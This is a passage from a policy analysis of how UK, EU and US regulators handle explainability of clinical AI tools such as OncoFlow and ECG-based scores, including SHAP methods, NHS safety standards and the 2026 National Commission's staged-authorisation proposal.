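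Their main example was OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, and another matches them to treatments using clinical guidelines and trial data. Its developers had written an explainability statement, a plain description of how the system reaches its suggestions. Participants found that current statements often lack detail about how users will interpret the information, and suggested a standard template, possibly endorsed by the MHRA. They also wanted systems to show what information is missing, so that clinicians can judge whether a suggestion is based on a complete record.

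OncoFlow is easier to explain than a learned biomarker because its suggestions can be traced to guidelines. The developer of an ECG score could describe its inputs, training data and accuracy in a statement, but could not cite a guideline linking a pattern in the tracing to weak pumping if nobody knows which pattern the network uses.

Participants also doubted the value of numerical methods such as SHAP and LIME. These methods rely on models that themselves need explaining, and the factors they identify may not match clinical reasoning. Participants suggested comparing several methods and checking whether clinicians find the results plausible. But agreement between methods depended on the type of network in Chapagai and colleagues' study, and a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output.

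In the same document, the MHRA describes a technical guide, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, on applying the standard device risk management method to machine learning. The guide defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include the weight of each input, such as blood pressure or cholesterol. If a system is too opaque for a full explanation, the manufacturer should justify this and add suitable mitigations.

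This guide comes closer than the AI Act to making manufacturers defend an unexplained score, but it still allows such scores. The maker of a test like ArteraAI Prostate could argue that validation on 886 patients justifies leaving the score unexplained, and that using it alongside other clinical information mitigates the risk. An assessor would then have to judge whether these measures address the particular danger that an unexplained score may fail in patients unlike those in the study. Testing more patients from underrepresented groups would address that danger better than a warning on the label.

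NHS organisations and their suppliers also have to follow two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160. They must keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, a document that sets out why the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu points out that the standards were written for predictable software and don't define interpretability for AI. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing documents, for example by using SHAP rankings to identify hazards and individual explanations to check that a model's reasoning matches clinical expectations. The only worked example is a simulated sepsis system. Using SHAP to look for hazards is sensible, since a ranking topped by antibiotic orders would point to a problem like the one in Epic's first sepsis score. Using it to confirm a model's clinical reasoning is riskier, because a model that relies on a shortcut can still produce a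 ranking that looks reasonable.

### What the UK commission has recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its main proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation after showing that the model works safely in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, a public way to look up their safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

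HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission was concerned that regulators have little understanding of the risks and benefits of AI products when manufacturers place them in Class I themselves. Some of these products may need outside review before use. The commission also called for clearer information for device users, and for contracts that state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital does.

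None of the recommendations in these summaries would require a physiological explanation, or even a list of influential inputs. This fits what the commission heard in workshops with 78 members of the public, whose top priority was accuracy and who saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the commission's technology group, said developers should be honest about uncertainty so that patients and clinicians can judge when to question an output.

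Staged authorisation could suit an unexplained score well, because supervised use can reveal problems that a validation study missed. As a condition of the first stage, regulators could require partner hospitals to scan some patients with low ECG scores, including some who take cancer drugs that weaken the heart.

The recommendations are not law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the commission as advising the government, which is to publish a cross-departmental response later.

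### The same biomarker in Europe and the United States

Suppose a company wants to sell a score that combines an ECG with a blood test to detect weak pumping. In the United States, the FDA would probably review it through the De Novo route, or through the 510(k) route if the agency accepted an existing score as the predicate. In the EU, a notified body would certify it in Class IIa or IIb. The company would need similar evidence in both places, and neither reviewer would require the company to show whether the score tracks slow conduction or weak muscle.

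In the EU, the duty to make the score interpretable will come from a general law that covers nearly all diagnostic AI from August 2028, unless the Commission limits it. In the US, the FDA sets special controls for each device type and otherwise relies on guidance. The EU approach is more uniform, but the FDA can be more specific, as when it required a human-factors test for sepsis devices.

Outsiders could also learn less about the European decision than about the FDA's. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, which is how the public knows that Prenosis tested the stability of its SHAP values. The MDR requires manufacturers to publish a summary of clinical performance only for Class III and implantable devices, so the evidence for a Class IIb score might never become public.

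US and EU rules differ most for software that does not analyse a signal or image. In the United States, a program that predicts cardiovascular events from familiar patient information can avoid device regulation if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations. In the EU, the same program would normally be a device of at least Class IIa, however well it explains its recommendations, because it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It would therefore also be high-risk under the AI Act.
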